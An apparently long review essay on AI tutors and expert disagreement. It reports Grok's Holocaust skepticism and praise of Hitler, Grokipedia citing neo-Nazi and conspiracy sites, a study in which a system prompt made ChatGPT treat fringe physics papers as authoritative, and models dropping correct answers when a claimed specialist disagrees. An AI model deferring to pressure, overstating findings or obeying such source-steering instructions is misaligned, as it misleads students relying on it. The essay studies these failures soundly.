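The high failure rates under pressure don't show that the models would give a distorted account to a student who simply asked what happened, because a model can write a patriotic museum label on request and still answer a direct question correctly. A history student might want the Soviet version of Kyshtym in order to analyse it, and OpenAI's rules allow one-sided writing on request. A student who already believes the Soviet version is more worrying. Some of the test's requests resemble those she might make, such as asking the model to debunk the accepted account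 or expose what it ignores, but the overall figure combines them with requests for a patriotic perspective.

### Distortion and ordinary revision

Ortu and colleagues call the distorted accounts "revisionist", but historians also use that word for their own normal work. Du Bois revised the history of Reconstruction, and Fritz Fischer revised the history of the First World War. A tutor that treated every departure from the mainstream account as propaganda would have rejected Du Bois's account in 1935.

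Fringe views differ from real disputes in how the writer treats evidence. In 2000 a British court ruled against David Irving, a writer who denied the Holocaust and had sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel. Richard Evans, a historian of Germany, had traced Irving's claims back to their sources for the defence and found misquoted and mistranslated documents. The errors consistently favoured Hitler, whereas honest mistakes would not all have favoured him.

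A government that promotes a distorted account often punishes people who check it, as the Soviet state did. Fischer's critics, by contrast, could read the same archives and publish their objections. HistoricalMisinfo gives the judges only two accounts of each event, so a sound new interpretation might match neither. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that historians' consensus can shift and that scholars may contest some of the labels.

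### Students who doubt the science

People often worry that a chatbot will back away from a scientific consensus to please a user who doubts it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The study kept each question about climate change, vaccines or evolution the same but varied the wording around it so that the user seemed neutral, concerned, mildly doubtful or strongly doubtful. It then counted phrases in the answers that asserted the consensus, hedged or suggested two equal sides.

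None of the models switched to false balance. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used phrases that asserted the consensus roughly three times as often. Qwen also asserted it more, though in a softer tone, while Mistral hardly changed.

Mistral's answers seem to have held steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral, where guessing would have been right half the time. A developer who looked only at the answers could wrongly conclude that Mistral had considered the user's doubt and kept its position.

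The results were less reassuring in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness score fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Llama also rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when a user was strongly sceptical, but Qwen did not. The conversations covered only a few questions, and larger models may behave differently.

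All three subjects have a strong consensus, so the study can't show whether Llama would also become more insistent about an open question. If a student doubted that minimum wages cost jobs and the tutor insisted more firmly that they do, the tutor would be hiding a real dispute.

### Grok and Grokipedia

The best-known cases of a chatbot promoting fringe views involve Grok. PolitiFact reports that in May 2025 it wrote that it was "skeptical" of historical data on how many Jews the Nazis killed. Grok later attributed this to a "programming error" that followed an unauthorised change on 14 May, according to The Independent. xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions that day, which led it to make claims about violence against white South Africans. However, The Decoder noted that the company had not said whether the change also caused the Holocaust replies. Grok's explanation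 is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for an error without access to the company's records.

In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". That explanation would fit the results of HistoricalMisinfo, in which models mostly supplied distorted history when users pushed for it.

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with articles written by Grok, cites fringe sources without users prompting it to. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its first 885,000 articles and found that 5.5% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, nine times the share on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

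Blacklisted sources made up only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, and an article can cite a site without endorsing it. Grokipedia also relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did. Wikipedia's editors wrote the blacklist, but ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with very low-quality sites making up three times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

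The wording of an article can matter more than its citations. The Intercept's *Elon Musk's Anti-Woke Wikipedia Is Calling Hitler "The Führer"* (2025) describes an entry on conspiracy theories about the 2012 Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting that devoted several paragraphs to "Initial Anomalies and Public Skepticism", a phrase that suggests investigators had left something unexplained. The climate entry was milder, naming burning fossil fuels as the root cause of warming but giving contrarian views a platform, according to Waldman (2025) in *Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate*.

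When Fortune (2025) asked xAI for comment on Grokipedia, it received a seemingly automatic reply: "Legacy Media lies." PinkNews' *The wildest statements made by Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’* (2025) quotes a fuller defence from Grok, which said that the encyclopedia puts "maximum truth-seeking over consensus-driven editing" and accused Wikipedia's volunteers of bias. Fortune cites some support for that accusation in a 2024 report by the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute. The report found suggestive evidence of political bias in how Wikipedia describes politicians, though this doesn't make InfoWars a good source on a school shooting.

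These examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Journalists choose striking cases, and Grokipedia had more than six million articles to choose from by mid-January 2026, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Systematic searches can also mislead. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI systems looked for patterns in other models' behaviour without proper statistical checks, 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false.

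### When the developer supplies fringe sources

A tutor built on a mainstream model can also promote fringe views if someone gives it the wrong documents. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two altered versions of ChatGPT 5.1, each with ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative physics. They told the model to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

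One altered version of ChatGPT covered the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but have no accepted theory that predicts its value. When asked whether a formula could express it exactly, ordinary ChatGPT answered that no valid formula existed, while the altered version answered that there were several. Two physicists rated ordinary ChatGPT's answers on the constant between 6 and 10 out of 10, and mostly rated the altered version's answers 0.

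The instructions were designed to produce this result, so it doesn't show that a model would choose fringe papers itself. But the researchers made the change without any retraining, and choosing the papers took only about ten hours for each subject. A student using the altered version could not see the instructions or tell where its answers came from.

### A test built for politics

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests whether they treat political views evenly. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help with the same subject from opposing political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored three things:

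- whether the two answers were similarly detailed and helpful, and offered evidence of similar strength
- whether they acknowledged opposing arguments
- whether the model refused to help.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, and its grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time.

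Like Stray's standard of equal approval, the test suits policy questions better than factual ones. It could reward false balance on a factual question, because the evidence for two factual claims is often unequal. Some of Anthropic's requests are for research that supports a position. Suppose one request were for research showing that humans are warming the planet, and its pair were for research showing that they are not. An honest model could offer decades of measurements for the first and very little for the second. It would lose marks because the evidence it gave was unequal, and could gain them by making the weak case look stronger.

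This would conflict with Anthropic's stated aims for Claude, which are to be factually accurate and to offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. But none of the three scores measures accuracy, so a model could do well on the test and still be inaccurate. There is no evidence that the test has made Claude less accurate about science. Anthropic presents it only as a measure of political bias, so a developer who used it to approve a biology tutor would be misusing it. It would be more suitable for the factual dispute over the minimum wage, where both sides can cite substantial research.

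### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also hide a dispute by stating one study's result too broadly. Suppose a tutor summarises Card and Krueger's New Jersey study as "raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment". The summary leaves out the place, the industry and the size of the increase, and a student who reads it has no reason to expect that other economists found job losses.

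In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for broad conclusions in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category of people or things rather than to those studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. For example, one paper reported that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

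Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. When LLaMA 3.3 was told to avoid inaccuracies, 93 of its 100 summaries had broad conclusions. Across the different instructions, LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek raised the share with broad conclusions by 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had broad conclusions.

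Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request, so a developer can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a tutor's instructions will help.

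These figures count departures from the original text, not false statements. "This drug lowers blood sugar" may be reasonable if many trials agree. Developers have also replaced all of these models. Two newer studies give some reason to think the problem continues. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study used only one model and one publisher's journals, but it is relevant to tutors with search tools, which often can read only the abstract. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how models, scientists and laypeople interpret unqualified scientific claims, and warned that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

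### Knowing that a question is open without saying so

Current models may recognise that a question is open and still fail to say so. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers were too recent to be in the models' training data, and he excluded them from the searches. He asked each model in an ordinary way whether anyone had studied the question, then asked separately for a yes or no.

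GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it typically called the question open but said earlier work had mostly answered it. Across the questions from new papers, 34 of the models' 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

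More capable models made better judgements but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they wrote, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Telling models to state their judgement first helped only a little, raising the share of clear answers from 52% to 63% when all six systems had the same papers. Zyskind instead built the answer from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

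A question nobody has studied is different from one that experts dispute, and the test covered only one field. But a tutor could easily make a similar mistake with the minimum wage. If a student asked what a $20 minimum would do in a poor rural state, the tutor might cite the California studies as if they were almost enough to answer her question. California's wages are much higher, and those studies covered only fast food.

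### When a specialist disagrees

An expert's prestige could lead a tutor to give that expert's fringe view too much weight, or to present one side of a real dispute as the winner. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, studied a simpler situation. They gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a text meant to determine the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another AI assistant disagreed, sometimes describing that assistant as a specialist in the field.

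All five models in the main test became less accurate after the specialist disagreed, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. A simple calculation explains why. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model abandons and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah.

In one version of the test, where the specialist also gave an argument, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right. It corrected 70% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Because it had far more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct, the corrections added only 5.7 points while the abandoned answers removed 25.4, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

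Much of this loss came from the disagreement itself, not the specialist label. To isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin attributed the same argument to an anonymous assistant and to a specialist. The specialist label made three models change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The average effect in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, was 2.0 points. In a related test, describing the specialist as someone who "may be wrong" reduced the changes, from 7.8% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

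None of this involved a real scholarly dispute, because the researchers left out ambiguous questions and the specialist always contradicted the model. The results suggest, but don't prove, that a student could sway an AI tutor by quoting an eminent economist. An economist's eminence would be a poor guide on the minimum wage, because James Buchanan and David Card both won the Nobel prize and disagreed about it.

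### Which error has more evidence behind it

When questions are neutral, there is better evidence that models overstate certainty than that they promote fringe views. Small and medium-sized models seldom endorsed distorted history unprompted, and three small models didn't switch to false balance when users doubted established science. By contrast, several widely used models routinely broadened the findings they summarised, and those that Polzak and colleagues tested struggled to recognise uncertain results. The rates aren't directly comparable, though, because changing a verb to the present tense is a much smaller fault than softening an account of a genocide.

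The evidence that models promote fringe views is strong in two narrower cases, when a user asks for a distorted account and when a developer tells the model to trust fringe sources. Developers can address the second case by restricting the sources. It is harder to decide how a tutor should respond to a student who asks for a distorted account, since she may want it for an essay about propaganda.

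Most of the evidence on overstated certainty is indirect, because it comes mainly from medical summaries and unstudied research questions rather than from disputes in which researchers had counted the experts on each side. Tests on settled questions can't provide the missing direct evidence, because a model that stated every claim with complete confidence could do well on them. Such a model would correctly tell students that humans are warming the planet, but it would also present the disputed claim that minimum wages reduce employment as settled.

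## What students take from hearing that experts disagree

A tutor that avoids overstating certainty will tell students more often that experts disagree. Supporters of teaching disputes expect this to teach students judgement. Critics expect many students to conclude that researchers know very little, or that one opinion is as good as another, and then to ignore sound advice as well as doubtful advice.

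Most experimenters have measured whether people believe or trust a message less after hearing about a disagreement. A drop in belief isn't always harmful. A student who becomes less sure that minimum wages cost jobs after seeing how economists voted has learned something true. A researcher interviewed for Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, says trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. The worrying result is distrust that spreads to findings no serious scholar disputes.

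### One comment from each side

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quoting one expert on each side misleads readers who can also see the full vote. He used real votes and comments from the Chicago panel of economists. In the main experiment, 393 American adults each saw the vote on one of four statements. Two had strong support. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The other two divided the panel. On one of these, the 2013 minimum wage question, 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed after Koehler excluded economists who gave no view.

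Some participants saw only the vote. Others also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two of them picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement.

People needed only the votes to judge how much economists agreed. For the carbon tax, the chance that two economists share an opinion is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%. For the minimum wage, it is 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36², or 35%. But people who also read the comments saw less difference between the agreed and the disputed questions, mainly because they underestimated agreement on the agreed ones. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the agreed questions to guide government policy. The order of the votes and comments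 did not affect how much agreement people perceived.

The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. The predictions about 20 more economists did not clearly change. Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews, with effect sizes (d) of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. An effect's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 62% of the other group.

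The largest of the three effects came when people had to rate each review before judging the film, which made them read it carefully. A tutor that asks a student to discuss two opposing quotations also directs her attention to them, so it might distort her impression more than a news article would. After reading one glowing and one scathing review for each of ten films, people also thought the critics disagreed much more in general. This isn't surprising, since Koehler chose the pairs because they conflicted, but a tutor that gives both sides of every topic could leave a similar impression of research as a whole.

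Quoting an expert from each side does little harm on the minimum wage, where economists are divided, but it would mislead students on whether vaccines cause autism. Clearly stating the consensus helps. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which such a statement reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. However, Koehler's readers had more precise information about the consensus, and the comments still influenced them. On a settled question, the tutor should therefore leave out the opposing quotation unless the student asks about that view.

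### Conflicting advice about food

Researchers have looked hardest in nutrition for evidence that distrust spreads from disputed advice to undisputed advice. In *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages* (2014), Rebekah Nagler analysed a survey that asked Americans about news on the benefits and risks of foods such as wine, fish and coffee. MJA InSight+ (2014) reports that 72% of the 631 respondents had medium or high exposure to contradictory information. People with more exposure were more confused about what to eat and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. This confusion and belief were associated with doubts about other advice, including advice to exercise and eat fruit and vegetables, which researchers don't dispute.

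A survey can't show whether conflicting stories cause confusion, because people who are already confused may notice such stories more. *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure* reports a randomised experiment with 901 American adults. Those who read contradictory articles about carbohydrates and fats became more confused than those who read consistent ones. They also expressed more backlash, meaning negative feelings about nutrition research and advice, than people who read nothing or read established health advice on other subjects.

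Conflicting news may also affect how people respond to later advice. *Vulnerability to the Effects of Conflicting Health Information* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) describes a "carry over" effect, in which people become less receptive to messages about healthy behaviour that scientists agree on. In another randomised study, of 3,920 people, conflicting messages reduced participants' desire to seek or share health information (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information*). A similar effect in students would be a serious problem for a tutor, which needs them to keep asking questions.

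The evidence is weaker on whether people then reject sound advice. In *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch (2023) repeated Nagler's survey with 700 people and found the same links. But people who reported seeing more conflicting information also intended more strongly to follow health recommendations. In Jesch's experiment, also with 700 people, conflicting messages raised confusion and backlash but only marginally lowered intentions to follow new advice. Across her studies, the effects on intentions were inconsistent and sometimes positive. So a student who hears that nutrition researchers disagree may well be confused or annoyed, but it is much less certain that she will reject sound dietary advice.

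### Disagreement, ranges and gaps

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, gathered 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants and sorted the messages by the kind of uncertainty they expressed:

- disagreement among experts or studies
- a numerical range or probability
- a known gap in the research
- a reminder that any finding may change.

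Most of the negative effects came from messages about expert disagreement, and by the reviewers' count, none of those messages had a positive effect overall. Giving ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none. Admitting a gap in knowledge had mixed effects, and few experimenters had tested a general reminder of uncertainty.

Later work suggests that giving a range can slightly reduce trust in a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combined four experiments and found a small drop (d = −0.15). Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people, but the range did not affect their trust in the source.

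Recent meta-analyses suggest that any loss of trust from disagreement is also small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) estimated the effect of reporting disagreement at d = −0.12. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies of all kinds of uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction.

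These results are compatible, because most studies are too small to detect an effect of −0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people in each group. That is nearly 1,100 when d is 0.12.

Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative when people believe the message less, find it less credible or are less willing to follow its advice. They left out experiments that measured whether people understood the message correctly. Less belief is a failure for a health campaign, but whether it is a failure for a tutor depends on how strong the evidence is. Under their definition, a student's justified doubt would count as a negative effect.

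People's reactions to disagreement and uncertainty also depend on what they already believe. One experiment in the review found that reports of disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that whether an admission of uncertainty reduces trust depends on how well the evidence fits the reader's beliefs. In another experiment in the review, people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than people who saw it as a collection of absolute truths. This last finding is the most useful of the three to a tutor, because schools can teach students to see science as a continuing debate.

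### Stating how many experts agree

Saying "97% of climate scientists agree" is the best-tested way to describe expert opinion. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave each of 10,527 people a message with this figure, a version adding that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, or an unrelated message.

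The 97% message raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus (d = 0.47) but changed their own beliefs about climate change much less (d = 0.06 to 0.10). Any effect on worry was about as small. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and the extra sentence about a crisis had no additional effect.

A tutor's figures on expert agreement may therefore correct a student's idea of what experts believe without much changing her own beliefs. This should partly reassure people who fear that reporting a majority view amounts to telling students what to think, but it also means that a percentage may not persuade a student who doubts the science.

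The message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or were on the political right, perhaps because their estimates had further to rise. An older experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review found that reports of higher agreement on environmental policy reduced support among people who distrusted scientists. The larger study gives little reason to expect such a backlash when a tutor only reports a figure.

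Accuracy matters because people can also absorb a wrong figure. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that agreement among climate scientists was 97% and others that it was 63%. The difference in perceived consensus shifted people's beliefs about climate change, so a tutor that reported the lower figure by mistake could shift students' beliefs too.

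### Saying in advance that advice may change

Students will sometimes hear that an answer they learned has changed. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, simulated this with 328 British adults in November 2020, before most people knew how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. One group read an announcement from a fictional official that a vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that some things might still be unknown. Both groups then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

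The two groups trusted the official equally after the announcement, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the new figure, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, by the same amount. The comparison is imperfect because the new figure was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 below the bottom of the range, so the cautious official had also been less wrong.

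In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in a study of 800 people that used an invented statement about a vaccine and heart inflammation. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) found that people thought worse of scientists when a description of COVID-19 guidance emphasised its inconsistency. They also found that a short warning that guidance might change countered this effect.

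Explaining how science works can also help. In *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023), 1,604 American adults saw conflicting health information, and some first read a short message about the process of scientific discovery. Those who read one were less inclined to argue against the science. The version based on a personal account worked slightly better than the two based on logic or analogy.

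*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* raises the untested possibility that reassurance works better when it comes from someone other than the person who admits the uncertainty. A tutor describes other people's research, so it can tell a student that nutritionists changed their advice on eggs because they ran better studies, without seeming to make excuses for itself.

### From one right answer to weighing reasons

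Students' ideas about knowledge affect how they interpret a dispute between experts. The psychologist William Perry interviewed Harvard undergraduates through their four years in the 1950s and 1960s. Many arrived expecting authorities to have the right answer, came to think that everyone was entitled to an opinion, and only later learned to judge some positions as better supported than others. Deanna Kuhn calls the three outlooks absolutist, multiplist and evaluativist.

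When a tutor says that economists disagree about the minimum wage, an absolutist student assumes that one group has made a mistake and wants to know which. A multiplist decides that it is all opinion, so her view is as good as theirs. An evaluativist asks which group has the better evidence. Critics worry about the multiplist, whose belief the tutor's statement could easily confirm.

Children usually begin as absolutists about facts, and many become multiplists in adolescence. A large share of adults never consistently reach the third outlook. Patricia King and Karen Kitchener, who divided this development into seven stages, found that American university seniors averaged about stage four, where people accept that knowledge is uncertain but treat their reasons for a belief as mostly personal. The interviews used in this research require people to explain their thinking aloud, so they may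 underrate younger students who reason better than they can describe.

Age is only a rough guide to how a student understands disagreement, because the same person can hold different outlooks on different subjects. In 2000 Kuhn and colleagues asked people from about age ten upwards about pairs of conflicting views, on subjects from music to what atoms are made of. They were most willing to accept that both sides could be right about taste, and least willing about the physical world. A 14-year-old may therefore think that archaeologists must find the one true date for Monte Verde while treating every account of Reconstruction as opinion. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues reported in 2004 that even children between five and nine treated disagreements about taste differently from disagreements about facts.

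Teaching can help, but probably not in one lesson. Kuhn and Amanda Crowell had American pupils debate social issues twice a week for three years, starting at about age 11. Pairs debated opposing pairs by instant message. By the end, they addressed both sides more often in essays on a new topic than a comparison class that had held ordinary discussions and written more essays. Kuhn and Crowell measured how pupils argued rather than their beliefs about knowledge, though the two are closely related.

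Tom Rosman and colleagues have given university students findings that seem to conflict but can be reconciled because they come from different conditions. Working out why the findings differed tended to move students towards weighing evidence. Research on saturated fat would suit this exercise, since the benefit of eating less of it depends on what people eat instead. The exercise would not work with the Monte Verde dispute, because that dispute is still unresolved.

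### From a news article to a conversation

Most of this evidence comes from adults who read one short text online, often for a small payment. A third of the people in the 27-country study were students, but 68% of the sample already had a degree. Gustafson and Rice excluded private conversations from their review. A student may also talk to the same tutor for years, and a ten-minute experiment can't show what she will think of researchers after hearing about fifty disputes.

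In 2022 Sacha Altay and colleagues tested ways of explaining that genetically modified food is safe to eat. A statement of the scientific consensus made people's attitudes somewhat more positive, and answers to common objections made them much more positive. People who picked objections from a menu in a simple chatbot changed their minds no more than people who read all the answers as a list.

Modern models can respond to what a person says. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choosing by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI about political issues were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message. The models that persuaded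 people most also tended to make less accurate claims.

The chatbot argued for one side in all three studies, so they can't show how a student reacts when a tutor tells her that experts are divided. They do suggest that results from news articles are more likely to understate a tutor's influence than to overstate it, whether the tutor is good or bad. People in Koehler's experiments made the basic mistake of giving two vivid comments more weight than the vote, and a student could make it just as easily in a conversation. The effects on trust are harder to apply to tutors, because a student's trust in a tutor her school supplied may differ from an adult's trust in a stranger's article.

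Unlike an article, a tutor can also check what the student has understood. After describing the economists' votes, it could ask, as Koehler did, how many of another 20 economists would agree. If the student says ten for a statement that 93% accept, the tutor can correct her immediately.

### Changing the answer to suit the student

When experts disagree, the evidence favours telling students both how many hold each view and why they differ. On the minimum wage, for example, a tutor can give the survey results and then explain why economists reach different answers. It can also say what most economists accept, such as that small increases are less risky than large ones, so that the student doesn't conclude that economists know nothing.

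A tutor should warn the student at the start that the answer may change, before she hears about a reversal elsewhere. The warning should specify what is uncertain, as in "New digging at Monte Verde could change this date." A general warning such as "science is always changing" doesn't do this, because it could apply equally to settled facts like the shape of the Earth.

None of these experiments compared answers designed for different ages, so the case for varying them rests on the research into how students think about knowledge. It seems sensible to give a younger pupil a firm fact first, then a single dispute and how researchers could resolve it. For an 11-year-old who asks when people first reached the Americas, the tutor might say:

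> Most archaeologists think people were living in the Americas more than 13,000 years ago, but they don't yet agree on how much earlier the first people came. Some footprints in New Mexico may be over 20,000 years old, though some researchers aren't sure about the dates. Scientists can check the dates by dating other things from the same ground, so they may know more by the time you leave school.

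The tutor can also teach a 17-year-old the argument about the dates. It can explain why critics distrusted the first dates, which came from the seeds of a water plant, and then ask her why dating pollen and quartz would address their objection better than dating more of the same seeds.

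## How to test whether a tutor's account matches expert disagreement

Where experts have voted on a statement, a tester can measure how far a tutor's account differs from the actual split. Suppose 45% of a panel of economists agree with a statement, 30% are uncertain and 25% disagree. One tutor tells a student that economists agree (100/0/0). Another describes two equal camps (50/0/50). A more careful tutor says that about half agree and the rest are evenly divided between uncertainty and disagreement (50/25/25).

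A simple score is the summed squared distance. For each of the three answers, the tester subtracts the experts' share from the tutor's and squares the difference, then adds up the results. For the tutor that says economists agree, this gives

(1 − 0.45)² + (0 − 0.30)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.455.

A perfect account scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. The table adds a settled question, on which 95% of the panel agree, 4% are uncertain and 1% disagree.

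| What the tutor conveys | Split question (45/30/25) | Settled question (95/4/1) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists agree (100/0/0) | 0.455 | 0.004 |
| Two equal camps (50/0/50) | 0.155 | 0.444 |
| A graded account (50/25/25) | 0.005 | 0.304 |

No fixed style does well on both questions. A tester who checked only the most common answer would miss this, because "economists agree" and the graded account both correctly present agreement as the most common answer to each question.

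A tutor can still lower its average error by giving the same answer to every question. If it always reported 70/17/13, the average of the two votes, it would score 0.094 on each question, a better average than any of the three styles in the table achieves. But the student would not learn which question is settled. Testers should therefore check that a tutor beats the best fixed answer.

Small differences in the score mean little when the panel is small. If 40 economists are randomly sampled from a profession that splits 45/30/25, a tutor that reports that exact split would still score about (1 − 0.45² − 0.30² − 0.25²) ÷ 40, or 0.016, on average, because the sample would differ from the profession by chance. The graded account's score of 0.005 is well below that, so a tester needs many questions to tell two good tutors apart.

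The squared distance also ignores the order of the answers. A tutor that reports 55/20/25 has moved 10 points from "uncertain" to "agree", while one that reports 55/30/15 has moved 10 points from "disagree" to "agree", which is a bigger mistake. Both have a squared distance of 0.02. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranked probability score, which compares running totals. The experts' totals are 45% and 75%. The first tutor's are 55% and 75%, and the second's are 55% and 85%, so their scores become 0.01 and 0.02.

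### Fifteen models and 885 statements

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared AI models with the economists on the Clark Center's American, European and finance panels. They collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 statements, dating from November 2011 to January 2026. They told 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to answer as expert academic economists. Each model chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", gave a short reason and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

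The models picked the panel's most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. GPT-5.2 picked it 63.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.9%. All but two of the models picked it more often than the economists themselves, who did so 52.4% of the time.

The models' answers were distributed very differently from the economists'.

| | Economists | Average of 15 models |
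|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | 0% |
| Mean confidence out of 10 | 5.78 | 7.47 |

The models avoided "strongly agree", but they also chose "uncertain" less often than the economists did and reported more confidence, so avoiding "strongly agree" does not by itself show that they were cautious. Gürdal and Torul suspect that models avoid the strongest wording because of the tuning developers do after the initial training.

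The models lowered their confidence when the economists split, though some only slightly. The researchers measured the split by the standard deviation of the votes on a five-point scale, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when half the panel agree and half disagree. For an increase of 1 in the standard deviation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1's by about 0.7. A student who relied on Grok 4.1's stated confidence would have had little warning that a question was disputed.

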